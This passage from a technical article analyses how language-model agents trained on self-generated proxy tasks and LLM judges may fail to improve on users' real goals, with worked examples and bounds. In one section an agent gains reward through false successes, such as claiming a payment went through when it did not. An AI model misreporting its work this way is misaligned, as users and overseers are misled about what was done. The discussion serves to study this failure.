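# Training goal-conditioned agents on proxy goals when the target goals cannot be observed

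## What the training goals and the target goals are

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts and receives numerical rewards, and a learning algorithm makes the better-rewarded behaviour more likely. In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, the agent also receives a goal as input, so that a single agent can learn to pursue many goals. Much of the research on such agents has assumed that developers know the target goals and can tell when the agent has reached one. Developers of agents built on large language models have the software in which the agent will work, but often have neither a list of what people will ask it to do nor a ready way to score the results. They therefore make up training goals and ways to score them, which raises the question of when skill at the training goals carries over to the target goals.

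AppWorld, a benchmark for language-model agents, is a suite of apps, including Spotify, that an agent operates through API calls (commands that one program sends to another). Suppose a developer puts an agent into the suite with no task list. The agent tries out calls and finds that it can log in to Spotify, list the genres, filter the artists and follow some of them. A language model then uses what the agent found to write a task, such as "follow every jazz artist on the list". *CuES* (Mai, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that produced similar tasks. The agent practises on many such tasks while a language model grades its attempts. These tasks are its training goals, or proxy goals. Users later bring their own requests, which are the agent's target goals. On AppWorld, a task counts as completed only when the agent passes all of its programmatic tests (Zhai, Tao and colleagues,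 2025, *AgentEvolver*), and the agent in this example never practised against those tests.

### A policy that takes the goal as input

The usual formal model of an agent in an environment is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states $\mathcal{S}$ (here, whatever the apps show the agent at a given moment), a set of actions $\mathcal{A}$ (the API calls), transition probabilities $\mathcal{P}(s' \mid s, a)$, which give the chance of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward function $r$. A discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The return of one run is the discounted sum of its rewards, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and its value function gives the expected return from each state when the agent follows that rule.

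Training on a single reward function produces an agent for one purpose, whereas a goal-conditioned policy takes the goal as an input. The policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid s, g)$ gives the probability of each action $a$ given the state $s$ and a goal $g$. Training adjusts the parameters $\theta$, which in a language-model agent are the network's weights. *Hierarchical Empowerment* (2023) credits the goal-conditioned decision problem partly to Kaelbling (1993). Zhai and colleagues adopt the corresponding value function from *Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015). Earlier systems kept a separate value function for each goal. Schaul's team trained a single function $V(s, g; \theta)$ on states and goals together, so that training on one goal could inform its estimates for a similar one.

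Schaul and colleagues then tested the function on goals left out of training. In a small grid world, they trained it on a random half of the possible goal positions, and its estimates for the other half were good enough to be useful. In a harder test, the grid had four rooms and the training goals were all in three of them, yet the resulting policy could reach goals in the fourth. They attributed the first result partly to a training set broad enough to cover the different parts of the goal space. For the second, they relied on describing goals and states with the same features, and on the agent having already encountered states in the fourth room.

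The distinction between training goals and test goals is as old as this line of work, but the early experiments used a simple setting. Each goal was a position on a grid, and the agent earned a reward of 1 for entering it. Schaul and colleagues chose this setting to "side-step the thorny issue of where goals come from". *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2023) also leaves the origin of goals out of its general definition, then lists the possibilities: the environment can supply the goals, the agent can set its own, or a social partner can influence which goals the agent adopts. The agent in the app suite sets its own goals during training, but its goals come from other people during evaluation.

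### An environment without rewards

Zhai and colleagues first remove the reward from the environment and call what remains, $\mathcal{E} = (\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{P})$, an interaction sandbox. The agent can act in it and observe what happens, but the sandbox does not define success or failure.

Success enters with the target. The goals on which the agent will finally be judged arrive with certain frequencies, and the target distribution $p_{\text{target}}(g)$ records them. For each goal a true reward $R_g(s, a)$ measures how well an action serves that goal. The target objective is the policy's expected true return over the target goals:

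$$J_{\text{target}}(\theta) = \sum_{g \in \mathcal{G}} p_{\text{target}}(g)\, V_\theta(g),$$

where $\mathcal{G}$ is the set of goals and $V_\theta(g)$ is the policy's value function for goal $g$, averaged over starting states: the return to expect when the true reward $R_g$ scores every step.

$J_{\text{target}}$ is the total true reward the agent earns in a run, averaged over many runs. For each run, a goal is drawn as often as users would bring it, and a starting state $s_0$ is drawn from the distribution $p_0$. If the true reward on AppWorld is 1 at the end of a run that passes every test and 0 otherwise, then, ignoring discounting, $J_{\text{target}}$ is the share of requests that the agent fulfils.

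The agent cannot train on this objective because both the target distribution and the true reward are missing. The target distribution is missing because the users have not asked for anything yet. The true reward is missing because somebody has to write a test for each goal, which requires knowing the goal and its right outcome. Zhai and colleagues point out that developers often do not know what the tools in a new environment can do, and that writing varied tasks by hand is laborious. The true reward is missing for the training goals too, because a task that a language model has just made up comes with no test suite. An agent could therefore practise on exactly the goals that users will bring and still learn from wrong scores.

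(In experiments the ignorance is partly a matter of discipline. AppWorld does come with human-made tasks, which researchers keep out of training in order to imitate a developer who has none.)

Two substitutes fill the gaps. A task mapping $F_{\text{task}}: \mathcal{E} \to \Delta(\mathcal{G})$ turns the environment into a probability distribution over the set of goals $\mathcal{G}$, and its output is the training distribution, $p_{\text{train}} = F_{\text{task}}(\mathcal{E})$. A proxy reward $\hat{R}_g$ takes the place of $R_g$. It can be the verdict of a language model that has read the record of the agent's run. Put together, they give the proxy objective:

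$$J_{\text{train}}(\theta) = \sum_{g \in \mathcal{G}} p_{\text{train}}(g)\, \hat{V}_\theta(g),$$

where $\hat{V}_\theta(g)$ is the return to expect when the proxy reward $\hat{R}_g$ does the scoring.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 70% of users' requests concern money and 30% concern music, and that the agent succeeds on 20% of the money requests and 80% of the music requests. Then $J_{\text{target}}$ is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38. The training tasks are 90% music and 10% money, because the agent happened to discover the music calls first. An accurate scorer would give the agent 0.74 on these tasks. But the judge passes half of the failed music runs, which raises the measured success rate on music to 90%. If it scores the money tasks accurately, $J_{\text{train}}$ is 0.83. Of the 0.45 gap between the two objectives, 0.36 comes from training on the wrong goals, which replacing the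 judge would not fix, and 0.09 comes from scoring errors.

Zhai and colleagues want $F_{\text{task}}$ and the proxy reward to be such that maximising $J_{\text{train}}$ improves $J_{\text{target}}$. The two objectives can still differ in value, so a gap between them need not be a failure. Improvement on the target objective caused by training on the proxy objective is called transfer.

The training distribution depends on more than the environment, although the notation $F_{\text{task}}(\mathcal{E})$ suggests otherwise. The mapping that Zhai and colleagues build also takes a profile of the environment and a statement of user preferences about the difficulty and style of the tasks, and they prepared both for each benchmark. Mai and colleagues give theirs a description of the environment and, optionally, a user's requirements and a set of example goals. Each of these inputs can bring someone's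 knowledge of the target goals into the training goals. "Unknown" therefore covers a range of cases, from a developer with no idea what users will want to one who could describe the requests fairly well but has no list of them.

### Two versions of the proxy objective

Both papers come from Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, a month apart, and all eight people who signed the second had also signed the first. The set-up is nearly the same in both. The proxy objective is not. In the notation used above, Mai and colleagues define it as

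$$J_{\text{train}}(\theta) = \sum_{g \in \mathcal{G}} p_{\text{train}}(g)\, V_\theta(g),$$

with no hat on the $V$. This is the value function from the target objective, and it contains the true reward $R_g$, which they have just described as unavailable during training. Taken literally, nobody could compute this proxy objective any more than the target objective it replaces. The estimate arrives later, in their account of the method. There they remark that a language model can hardly judge a run directly with anything close to $R_g$, and they give it a "guideline" to help, meaning the sequence of actions from which the system derived the task in the first place. The judge's score with that help is their $\hat{R}_g$. In practice, then, they too train on a proxy reward.

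The overlap in authorship suggests that the difference is shorthand more than a disagreement. One can defend the shorthand as an idealisation that assumes scoring works in order to study the choice of goals by itself. But in the hatless version, the proxy and target objectives differ only in the distribution of goals, so the formula leaves out the judge's errors. A reader would conclude that nothing else can go wrong once an agent has the right training goals. In the invented example, the 0.09 would be left out. The version of Zhai and colleagues is preferable because it includes the proxy reward in the objective from the start, which keeps errors in scoring separate from errors in the choice of goals.

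### When the designer knew the goals

Standard goal-conditioned research also has a $p_{\text{target}}$ and an $R_g$, but takes them as given. *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes the desired goal distribution and the reward function in the tuple that defines its problem. *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (2023) states, "We assume sampling access to p(g)."

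The older work closest to the present problem is Goal GAN, a method that first circulated in 2017 and already trained agents on generated goals. *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Florensa, Held and colleagues, 2018) tested it on simulated movement tasks, such as steering a four-legged robot to chosen positions. An untrained policy reaches almost none of the goals in a large space, so most practice earns no reward and the agent learns nothing from it. Florensa's team therefore had the agent practise on goals of intermediate difficulty, those that the current policy reached with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9. After each round of training, they labelled each goal just tried as suitable if it fell in this range and unsuitable if not. They used the labels to train a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network proposes new goals and another tells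 suitable goals from the rest. The proposals became the goals of the next round, and they grew harder as the policy improved.

Here too the agent trained on one distribution of goals and was tested on another, but the designers knew the test distribution and chose to train on a different one. They took the test distribution to be uniform over the goal space and could have sampled from it at any time. They could also score any goal $g$ with a few lines of code, even if no human had looked at it, because the reward was 1 if the agent's state fell within a set tolerance of $g$ and 0 otherwise. Florensa and colleagues also assumed a continuous goal space, in which a policy that has practised enough goals in one area will learn to reach the others in that area. This is plausible for positions on a floor, but requests in English have no agreed measure of distance, and whether following jazz artists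 is "near" building a playlist would have to be found by experiment.

Researchers still train agents at the edge of their competence, though they no longer rely on those assumptions. The survey *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026) cites Florensa and colleagues for this practice, then discusses current generators of tool-use tasks that adjust difficulty to the success rate of the solver, the model learning the tasks.

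Older designers knew both which goals mattered and how to score them, and other recent work has restored only one of the two. In *State2State* (2026), an agent explores an environment and collects states, then trains to get back to them from a given starting point. It succeeds if its final observation matches the intended one. This removes most of the doubt about scoring, as long as observations reveal the part of the state that matters, but users may not care about reaching those states, so the method serves as preparation for later training on tasks that people have specified. In *OpenSkill* (2026), the agent knows the instructions of its target tasks but has no rewards or verifiers for them until the final evaluation, so it must build its own practice tasks and checks from public documentation and similar material. The developer of the app-suite agent has to worry both that the agent will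 be scored accurately on irrelevant goals, as can happen with the first method, and that it will misjudge its work on the right goals, as can happen with the second.

Researchers disagree about how to ensure that improving $J_{\text{train}}$ also improves $J_{\text{target}}$. Some, including the two Tongyi Lab teams, think well-designed training goals are enough. Others think that choosing training goals well requires a reference set, a small sample of problems that represents the target. A more cautious group would train for the worst possible target rather than guess at the real one, by keeping the agent's regret low. Regret is the gap between the agent's return and that of the best policy for the same goal. Still others think the main danger is optimising any proxy too hard, because a measure that is optimised hard enough tends to stop tracking what it measured (Goodhart's law).

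## Why progress on training goals need not be progress on target goals

In the invented example of money and music requests, the agent scored 0.83 on the proxy objective and 0.38 on the target objective. A constant gap of 0.45 would do no harm, because every gain on the training goals would come with an equal gain on the target goals. The gap becomes a problem if it widens during training, which can happen for two reasons that a little algebra separates.

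### Splitting the gap

Take the true value averaged over the training goals, and both add it to and subtract it from the difference between the objectives:

$$J_{\text{target}}(\theta) - J_{\text{train}}(\theta) = \underbrace{\sum_{g} \big[p_{\text{target}}(g) - p_{\text{train}}(g)\big]\, V_\theta(g)}_{\text{goal term}} \; + \; \underbrace{\sum_{g} p_{\text{train}}(g)\,\big[V_\theta(g) - \hat V_\theta(g)\big]}_{\text{reward term}}$$

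The goal term is the true value averaged over the target goals, minus the true value averaged over the training goals. The reward term is the true value minus the proxy value, both on the training goals. Zhai and colleagues define the two objectives but do not split the difference between them into terms, so this derivation is original, though it uses only their definitions. In the money and music example, the goal term is −0.36 and the reward term is −0.09. They are negative because the proxy objective is higher.

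These shares depend on where we measure the scoring errors. The judge inflates the success rate on music by 0.10, and music makes up 30% of users' requests, so its errors add only 0.03 on the target goals, which leaves 0.42 for the choice of goals. Both calculations are correct, but measuring on the training goals is more useful to a developer because those are the runs the judge scores during training.

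A similar split appears in domain adaptation, where a classifier is trained on one source of examples and used on another. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) bounds a classifier's error on the target by the sum of its error on the source, a divergence between the two distributions of inputs, and the difference between the rules that label them. Tian (2024) proves a version of the bound in *Lecture 2* by the same trick of adding and subtracting. The difference between labelling rules corresponds to the reward term. That difference is a fixed number whatever the classifier does, but the reward term changes as an agent learns, because the agent produces the runs that its judge scores.

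### How large the goal term can get

The total variation distance between two distributions is the share of weight one would have to move to turn one into the other:

$$d_{\text{TV}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{g} \big|p_{\text{target}}(g) - p_{\text{train}}(g)\big|.$$

In the worst case, all of that weight sits on the agent's best goals in one distribution and on its worst goals in the other. The size of the goal term is therefore at most $(V_{\max} - V_{\min})\, d_{\text{TV}}$, where $V_{\max}$ and $V_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest values of $V_\theta(g)$. (The divergence in the theorem of Ben-David and colleagues is twice the total variation distance, which makes their bound looser than it needs to be. Tian uses the distance itself.)

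An invented example with four families of goals illustrates the bound. Users make requests from families A, B and C, but the task generator writes mostly goals from family D. The agent starts with a success rate of 0.4 on every family. The rewards are always correct, so the reward term is zero.

| Family | Target weight | Training weight | Success before | Success after | Change in $J_{\text{target}}$ | Change in $J_{\text{train}}$ |
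|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.45 | +0.025 | +0.005 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.45 | +0.015 | +0.005 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | −0.040 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0 | +0.400 |
| All | 1 | 1 | | | 0 | +0.41 |

The proxy objective rises from 0.40 to 0.81, while the target objective starts and ends at 0.40. A developer watching the training curve would see the success rate double. Nearly all of that gain comes from family D, which no user asks for. The target objective doesn't change because the small gains on A and B exactly offset the loss on C.

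The differences in weight are 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8, so the total variation distance, which is half their sum, is 0.8. At the end of training the success rates range from 0.2 to 0.9, so the bound limits the goal term's size to 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. The actual goal term is −0.41. At the start of training it was zero, although the distance was the same, because an agent that is equally good at every goal scores the same under any weights. The goal term's size cannot exceed the distance, but it gets closer to that limit as the agent's success rates become more uneven.

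Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *What is Essential for Unseen Goal Generalization of Offline Goal-conditioned RL?*, prove a more elaborate bound for goal-conditioned agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded runs. One term depends on how closely the agent imitates a stand-in for an expert, another on how far the stand-in is from a real expert, and a third shrinks as the number of samples grows. The last term is a divergence between the training and test distributions over pairs of states and goals. They call it "hard to minimize without any information about the testing distribution" and limit its worst case instead.

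The distance between the training and test goal distributions does not by itself determine whether skill will carry over. In one of the paper's experiments, agents had to reach points on a plane. The recorded runs and their goals lay mainly on the upper half of a circle of radius 10, and the test goals lay on full circles of radius 10 and 20. Hardly any goal on the larger circle can have appeared in training, so the total variation distance for those goals must be close to 1, and the bound allows almost any result. An agent that imitated clean expert runs still generalised well to the unfamiliar goals. The best rule is the same everywhere on the plane (move towards the goal, by at most one unit in each dimension), so an agent that has learned it can reach any point. When the recordings were noisy, the same method fitted the noise and failed. An agent trained with a method designed to avoid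 actions outside the data stayed in the upper half of the plane even when the data were clean.

So the learning method and the quality of the data changed the outcome even though the goals stayed the same. The total variation bound does not capture these effects because it treats any two different goals as having nothing in common. Bounds that account for how similar goals are can be tighter, but they require a definition of similarity.

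### Scoring errors grow with the agent's skill at earning the score

Written out in full, the reward term is

$$\sum_{g} p_{\text{train}}(g)\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\!\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \big(R_g(s_t,a_t) - \hat R_g(s_t,a_t)\big) \,\Big|\, g\right],$$

where the expectation runs over whatever the current policy $\pi_\theta$ does. The policy therefore appears in the error itself. This follows from the way Zhai and colleagues define the two value functions, although they do not draw the consequence: a judge that never changes can be accurate at the start of training and badly wrong at the end.

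Suppose that at first, 40% of an agent's runs on the training goals succeed, 58% fail and are marked as failures by the judge, and 2% fail but are marked as successes, perhaps because the agent says a payment went through when it did not. The measured success rate is 0.42, which is 0.02 too high. Training rewards the false successes as much as the real ones. If, after training, 50% of runs succeed, 20% are marked as failures and 30% are false successes, the measured rate is 0.80 and the true rate is 0.50. The error has grown from 0.02 to 0.30, even though the judge would still give each run the same verdict as before.

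How exposed a judge is depends on what it checks. Zhai and colleagues' judge compares the agent's run with a reference solution recorded during exploration, and looks for each critical step or a functional equivalent. It gives zero to runs with irrelevant or redundant steps that lack a clear justification, which rules out some easy ways to get credit. It could still pass a run that contains every listed step but gets one detail wrong. The judge also gives graded scores, so a failed attempt can get a low but nonzero score, depending on its efficiency and intermediate mistakes. The reward term is then nonzero even when the judge makes no mistakes, because a test suite that requires complete success would give the same attempt zero.

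A constant difference of that kind is harmless, but training on the proxy helps only if the behaviour that raises the proxy score also raises the true one. In the three-kinds example it does for a while, raising the true success rate by 0.10. This may not last, and studies of over-optimisation examine the point at which the true objective begins to fall.

### What full coverage guarantees

The total variation bound limits the gap between two scores. A developer may want the stronger assurance that an agent that has mastered the training goals has also mastered the target goals. This requires each target goal to appear in training often enough.

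Let $V^*(g)$ be the value of the best policy for goal $g$, and let the agent's shortfall on that goal be its regret, $V^*(g) - V_\theta(g)$, which can never be negative. Suppose that no goal is more than $C_{\text{cov}}$ times as frequent in the target as in training, so that $p_{\text{target}}(g) \le C_{\text{cov}}\, p_{\text{train}}(g)$ for every $g$. Multiplying each goal's shortfall by both sides and adding up gives

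$$\sum_g p_{\text{target}}(g)\big[V^*(g) - V_\theta(g)\big] \;\le\; C_{\text{cov}} \sum_g p_{\text{train}}(g)\big[V^*(g) - V_\theta(g)\big].$$

The average shortfall on the target is at most $C_{\text{cov}}$ times the average shortfall in training, as long as the training shortfall is a true one. If $C_{\text{cov}}$ is finite and the training shortfall goes to zero, so does the target shortfall.

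The derivation is original but modelled on an established result by Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019). *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* studies an agent that trains from one distribution of starting states, $\mu$, and is judged on another, $\rho$. Its *distribution mismatch coefficient* is the largest ratio between the time an optimal policy spends in a state, when it starts from $\rho$, and the weight that $\mu$ gives to that state. The paper proves that the shortfall under $\rho$ is at most this coefficient, divided by $1-\gamma$, times the largest first-order improvement still available under $\mu$. The theorem is about states, but we can extend it to goals by treating the goal as a part of the state that never changes during a run. The coefficient is then infinite whenever a target goal is missing from training.

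In the money and music example, money requests are 7 times as frequent in the target as in training (70% against 10%), so $C_{\text{cov}}$ is 7. If a perfect policy could fulfil every request, guaranteeing 90% success on the target would require a true training success rate of about 98.6%. The bound is of little use for a partly trained agent. At the example agent's training success rate of 0.74, the bound on its target shortfall is 7 times 0.26, or 1.82, but no shortfall can exceed 1.

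Even with true rewards and finite $C_{\text{cov}}$, the target objective can fall while the agent improves on the training goals. Suppose success on music rises from 80% to 90% and success on money falls from 20% to 10%. The agent's true score on the training goals rises from 0.74 to 0.82, but its score on the target goals drops from 0.38 to 0.34. From finite coverage we can infer how a perfectly trained agent would do on the target goals, but very little about how its target score changes during training.

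Wrong rewards add a further cost. Suppose that the true and proxy values of any policy differ by at most $e$ on any goal. The proxy may understate the best policy by $e$ and overstate the agent by $e$, so the true shortfall on a goal can exceed the proxy shortfall by $2e$. Averaging over the training goals and applying the coverage bound gives

$$\text{target shortfall} \;\le\; C_{\text{cov}}\,\big(\text{proxy training shortfall} + 2e\big).$$

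With $C_{\text{cov}} = 7$ and $e = 0.02$, an agent with a perfect proxy score could still fall short by 0.28 on the target. Poor coverage magnifies scoring errors because scoring mistakes on a goal that is rare in training hardly change the training average, but may affect most of what users ask for. The value of $e$ must also hold for the fully trained agent's runs, so a developer who compares the judge with human verdicts on early runs and finds an error of 0.02 has not established that $e$ is 0.02.

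In the four-family example, the ratios for A, B and D are 5, 3 and 0. For C the ratio is 0.2 divided by zero, so $C_{\text{cov}}$ is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee, however well the agent does in training. Moving 1% of the training weight from D to C would make $C_{\text{cov}}$ finite but still large, at 20. Guaranteeing 90% success on the target goals would then require 99.5% success in training.

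### What a single training step does

Coverage concerns the end of training. For the next step there is a simpler condition. The gradient $\nabla J_{\text{train}}$ is the direction in parameter space in which the proxy objective rises fastest, and a plain training step moves the parameters a short way along it. With step size $\eta$, the effect on the target objective is

$$J_{\text{target}}(\theta + \eta \nabla J_{\text{train}}) \approx J_{\text{target}}(\theta) + \eta\, \nabla J_{\text{target}} \cdot \nabla J_{\text{train}}.$$

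If the inner product of the training-goal and target-goal gradients is positive, a small enough training step improves performance on the target goals, and if it is negative, the step worsens it. If the inner product is zero, the effect depends on terms that the first-order approximation leaves out. Real training uses noisy estimates and modified gradients, so the sign of the inner product indicates a step's likely effect but does not guarantee it.

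*Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity* (Du, Czarnecki et al., 2018) uses the condition for a neighbouring problem, in which a network trains on an auxiliary task to get better at a main one. In its example, the network has a single parameter $\theta$, a main loss of $(\theta - 10)^2$ and an auxiliary loss of $\theta^2$. At $\theta = -20$, both losses fall as $\theta$ rises, so training only on the auxiliary loss reduces the main loss from 900 to 100, after which it stops improving. At $\theta = 5$, the gradients point in opposite directions, and the same training raises the main loss from 25 to 100. Whether the auxiliary task helps therefore depends on how much the network has already learned.

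They caution that gradient similarity is local and doesn't support firm conclusions about the whole course of training. In their image recognition tests, gradients were more similar when the two classes were alike, such as two kinds of multi-hulled boat. For unlike classes, such as traffic lights and rock pythons, the similarity was mostly negative. Their method uses this similarity as a training signal, which requires data from the main task.

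For goal-conditioned agents one can take the inner product apart by goals, which is again an original step:

$$\nabla J_{\text{target}} \cdot \nabla J_{\text{train}} = \sum_{g}\sum_{h} p_{\text{target}}(g)\, p_{\text{train}}(h)\; \nabla V_\theta(g) \cdot \nabla \hat V_\theta(h).$$

Each product on the right measures whether practice on training goal $h$ improves target goal $g$. If the agent kept separate parameters for every goal, practice on one goal would not affect the others, and only the products with $g = h$ would remain. With true rewards, each of those is a squared length and cannot be negative, so no small step along the gradient could make the target objective worse. A language-model agent uses one network for all goals, so practice on playlist goals can improve performance on payment goals and worsen it on message goals.

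The agent never practised goals in family C, but its success rate on them fell from 0.4 to 0.2 because the families shared parameters. With separate parameters, that rate would not have fallen, and the target objective would have risen from 0.40 to 0.44.

### When wrong weights do no harm

In theory, a developer does not need to get the frequencies of the training goals right. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 1959 theorem of Bellman and Dreyfus, which shows that a single policy can be optimal from every starting state. If the goal is treated as part of the state, the theorem also gives a single policy that is optimal for every goal. That policy maximises the average value over goals under any weights. Conversely, a policy that maximises $J_{\text{train}}$ with true rewards must be optimal for each goal with positive weight, because otherwise it could improve on one goal without doing worse on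 another. If those goals include every target goal, the policy is optimal for the target too.

The weights drop out of the argument because they don't affect a policy's value on any given goal. *Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization* (2026) uses the same fact to extend some of its results from uniformly distributed goals to any goal distribution, though some of its other equalities weaken to inequalities. Something similar holds for the weights that training gives to states. *Analysis of On-policy Policy Gradient Methods under the Distribution Mismatch* (2025) finds that updates with mismatched weights still converge to the best policy when the policy has a separate entry for each state and action. In its test cases, the coefficient that describes the last stage of convergence was sometimes smaller and sometimes larger than under exact updates,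 depending on the initial states.

Wrong weights do no harm in the end only if the rewards are correct, training covers every target goal, the network can handle all the goals together, and training runs to the optimum. If any of these conditions fails, an agent can score well in training without serving its users.

If a target goal has no weight in training, many policies that do equally well in training will differ on that goal. How the agent behaves on that goal then depends on how it generalises. A training distribution can also include the right goals but leave out important situations. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) models an agent trained almost entirely in situations that don't distinguish the intended goal from a proxy, then deployed mostly in situations that do.

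**Interference between goals.** A network with limited capacity may have to do worse on one goal to do better on another, and the training weights then determine which goal it favours. Suppose the money and music agent can reach 90% on one kind of request only if it stays at 50% on the other. If music has 90% of the training weight, training favours the music specialist, which scores 0.86 in training and 0.62 on the target. The money specialist would have scored 0.78 on the target, but only 0.54 in training. In classification, Ben-David and colleagues measure this conflict by the smallest combined error that any single classifier can achieve on source and target. When that error is large, they conclude, we cannot expect to find a good target classifier by reducing the source error. For a gradient method with rescaled updates, Agarwal and colleagues derive a bound in which the mismatch coefficient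 multiplies only the approximation error, which remains when the class of functions cannot fit the values exactly. If the class can fit them, the bound no longer depends on the coverage of states, although it still depends on the coverage of features.

**Unfinished training.** Developers stop training when the money runs out or performance levels off, and by then the agent has usually improved most on the goals it trained on most often. Agarwal and colleagues also prove that the speed of ordinary gradient methods must depend on coverage, even with exact gradients. In their example, a chain of states with a reward only at the far end, the gradient becomes vanishingly small. A goal that makes up a thousandth of the training tasks is technically covered, but the agent may still be nearly useless at it when training stops.

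Wrong rewards are a cause independent of the others. An agent with unlimited capacity, trained to the optimum on exactly the target goals, will learn the policy that the judge rewards most. That policy will also be best for users only if the judge's errors do not change which policy ranks first.

These causes differ in how bad the result can be. With true rewards and no interference, missing goals and unfinished training leave the agent where it started on the neglected goals, so its users gain less than the training score suggests. The target objective can fall only if there is interference or a wrong reward. In the four-family example, the damage required both a missing goal and interference, because the training score did not include C and so training did nothing to prevent the loss there.

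### Why a developer cannot check these conditions

Every condition depends on something the developer lacks. Computing the total variation distance or $C_{\text{cov}}$ requires the target distribution. Computing the error $e$ requires the true reward, and computing the inner product of the gradients requires both the target distribution and the true reward.

In the four-family example, a developer sees the agent end at 0.45 on A and B and at 0.90 on D. The target objective has not changed if users bring the requests in the table, but it has risen by 0.41 if they want what the generator wrote. The training records are identical in both cases, so analyzing them cannot show which case holds. Scoring creates the same problem, because a judge's score of 0.80 may reflect a real success rate of 80%, or a rate of 50% plus many failures mistakenly passed.

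A list of real requests would help, but guarantees would still be hard to get. Ben-David and colleagues point out that finite samples are not enough to accurately estimate the variation divergence between arbitrary distributions. They replace it with a weaker measure that considers only the differences a given class of classifiers could detect. This measure can be estimated by training a classifier to tell source examples from target examples. The better the classifier does, the further apart the two distributions are. The method doesn't need labels, but it does need samples from the target.

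*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) examines what a learner can achieve with labelled source examples and unlabelled target examples. It assumes that the same input has the same correct label in both domains, and shows that no algorithm is guaranteed to succeed under this assumption. This remains true if one adds either the assumption that the two sets of inputs are similar or the assumption that some simple classifier does well on both. In one example, points lie at equal steps along a line and alternate between the source, where every label is 0, and the target, where every label is 1. If the points are dense enough, the two sets are almost indistinguishable without their labels. A simple threshold can classify either set perfectly, but the best threshold for the source is wrong on nearly all of the target.

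Re-weighting source examples to resemble the target can also make the result on the target worse. Ben-David and colleagues construct pairs of tasks that look the same in the training data, yet re-weighting greatly improves the result on one and badly damages it on the other. A developer who adjusts an agent's mix of training tasks to match a guess about users takes a similar risk, with less information than the learner in these theorems has.

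These are worst-case results about classifiers, and the paper notes that adaptation clearly works in practice. Requests to the same suite of apps share tools, login procedures and a language, which makes an arrangement like the alternating points unlikely. But this is an assumption about the target that training data cannot confirm. Mai and colleagues measure how close their generated tasks are to the intended ones by converting both into numerical vectors and computing a distance between the two sets of vectors. This requires original tasks to compare against, which their benchmarks included but a developer who has only the apps would lack.

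## First view: well-designed training goals are enough

A developer who cannot measure how far the training goals are from the target goals can still choose how to design the training goals. Mai and colleagues focus on this design, and want training goals to be executable, diverse and relevant. A goal is executable if the environment permits it and it ends in a recognisable outcome. A set of goals is diverse if it spreads its weight over different entities, actions and constraints. A goal is relevant if it stays close in meaning and difficulty to the tasks of the final evaluation. They argue that training goals with all three properties make the proxy objective informative about the target objective.

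Each property guards against a different failure. Executability rules out impossible tasks, such as following an artist in an app that has no function for it. If the judge gives every attempt at such a task a zero, the agent has wasted its practice, and if the judge passes some attempts, the agent learns to look successful. Diversity guards against missing goals, since $C_{\text{cov}}$ is infinite if even one target goal has no weight in training. Relevance guards against putting too much weight on goals that users don't have. In the four-family example, 80% of the training tasks came from a family that no user asks for, and Mai and colleagues warn of such drift towards "off-topic but easy objectives".

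Nothing on this list remedies errors by the judge or interference between goals. The three properties are design rules that Mai and colleagues support with experiments, not a proof.

### How CuES makes a task

CuES (Curiosity-driven and Environment-grounded Synthesis) makes tasks in five stages. In the experiments, a larger model, Qwen-Plus, made the tasks, and a separate agent model with 14 billion parameters later trained on them. A Spotify task like the one in the opening example illustrates each stage. Mai and colleagues report the workflow behind it, but the other details below are invented.

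**Requirement confirmation.** The system reads a description of the apps and extracts a pool of concepts, such as "artist", "genre", "playlist" and "follow". It also writes a few principles for which kinds of action to try first. If the developer supplies example goals, the system adds their nouns and verbs to the pool. It filters the pool by any requirement the developer gives, such as "music only".

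In curious exploration, an explorer sees the calls it can currently make, the principles, and a few concepts drawn at random from the concept pool. If it draws "genre" and "follow", it might log in, list the genres, filter the artists by jazz and follow those it finds. A memory of earlier runs in the same environment steers it towards calls it has not yet tried. The system records each step as a state, an action and an observation. The explorer was allowed 500 runs of up to 30 steps each.

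In task abstraction, a model reads 30 consecutive steps and looks for stretches that add up to something a person might want. A window of that size contains 435 stretches of two or more steps, most of them pointless. The model writes the goal "follow the jazz artists on Spotify" from the stretch that starts with the login and ends with the last follow, and it keeps the sequence of actions as the judge's guideline. It also gives the pair of goal and guideline a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the system discards pairs below 0.7. A list of earlier goals helps prevent duplicates.

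For quality control, a second agent attempts the task using the guideline and may depart from it only slightly. A judge then checks that the agent reached the goal and kept to the guideline. If the goal was to follow all the jazz artists but the recorded steps followed only one, the judge should reject it at this stage.

**Goal rewriting** adds hints from the guideline to a goal's wording, one round at a time. For example, the first round turns "Follow the jazz artists on Spotify" into "use the genre filter to follow the jazz artists on Spotify", and the second adds a mention of listing the genres first. After $L$ rounds, each task has $L+1$ versions, which get easier as the hints accumulate.

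Mai and colleagues say the rewriting contributes to diversity and relevance. But all the versions have the same solution, so rewriting cannot add a missing kind of goal. It more plausibly helps with unfinished training, because a weak agent that never completes a task without hints may complete the version with hints and earn a reward to learn from.

CuES explores first and writes tasks afterwards, so its tasks can be carried out. Methods that start from written goals often produce instructions that read well but fail when tried. However, CuES can only write tasks based on what the explorer has seen. If the explorer never opens the payment app, the tasks will include no requests involving money, and no later stage can add them.

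### How AgentEvolver makes and scores a task

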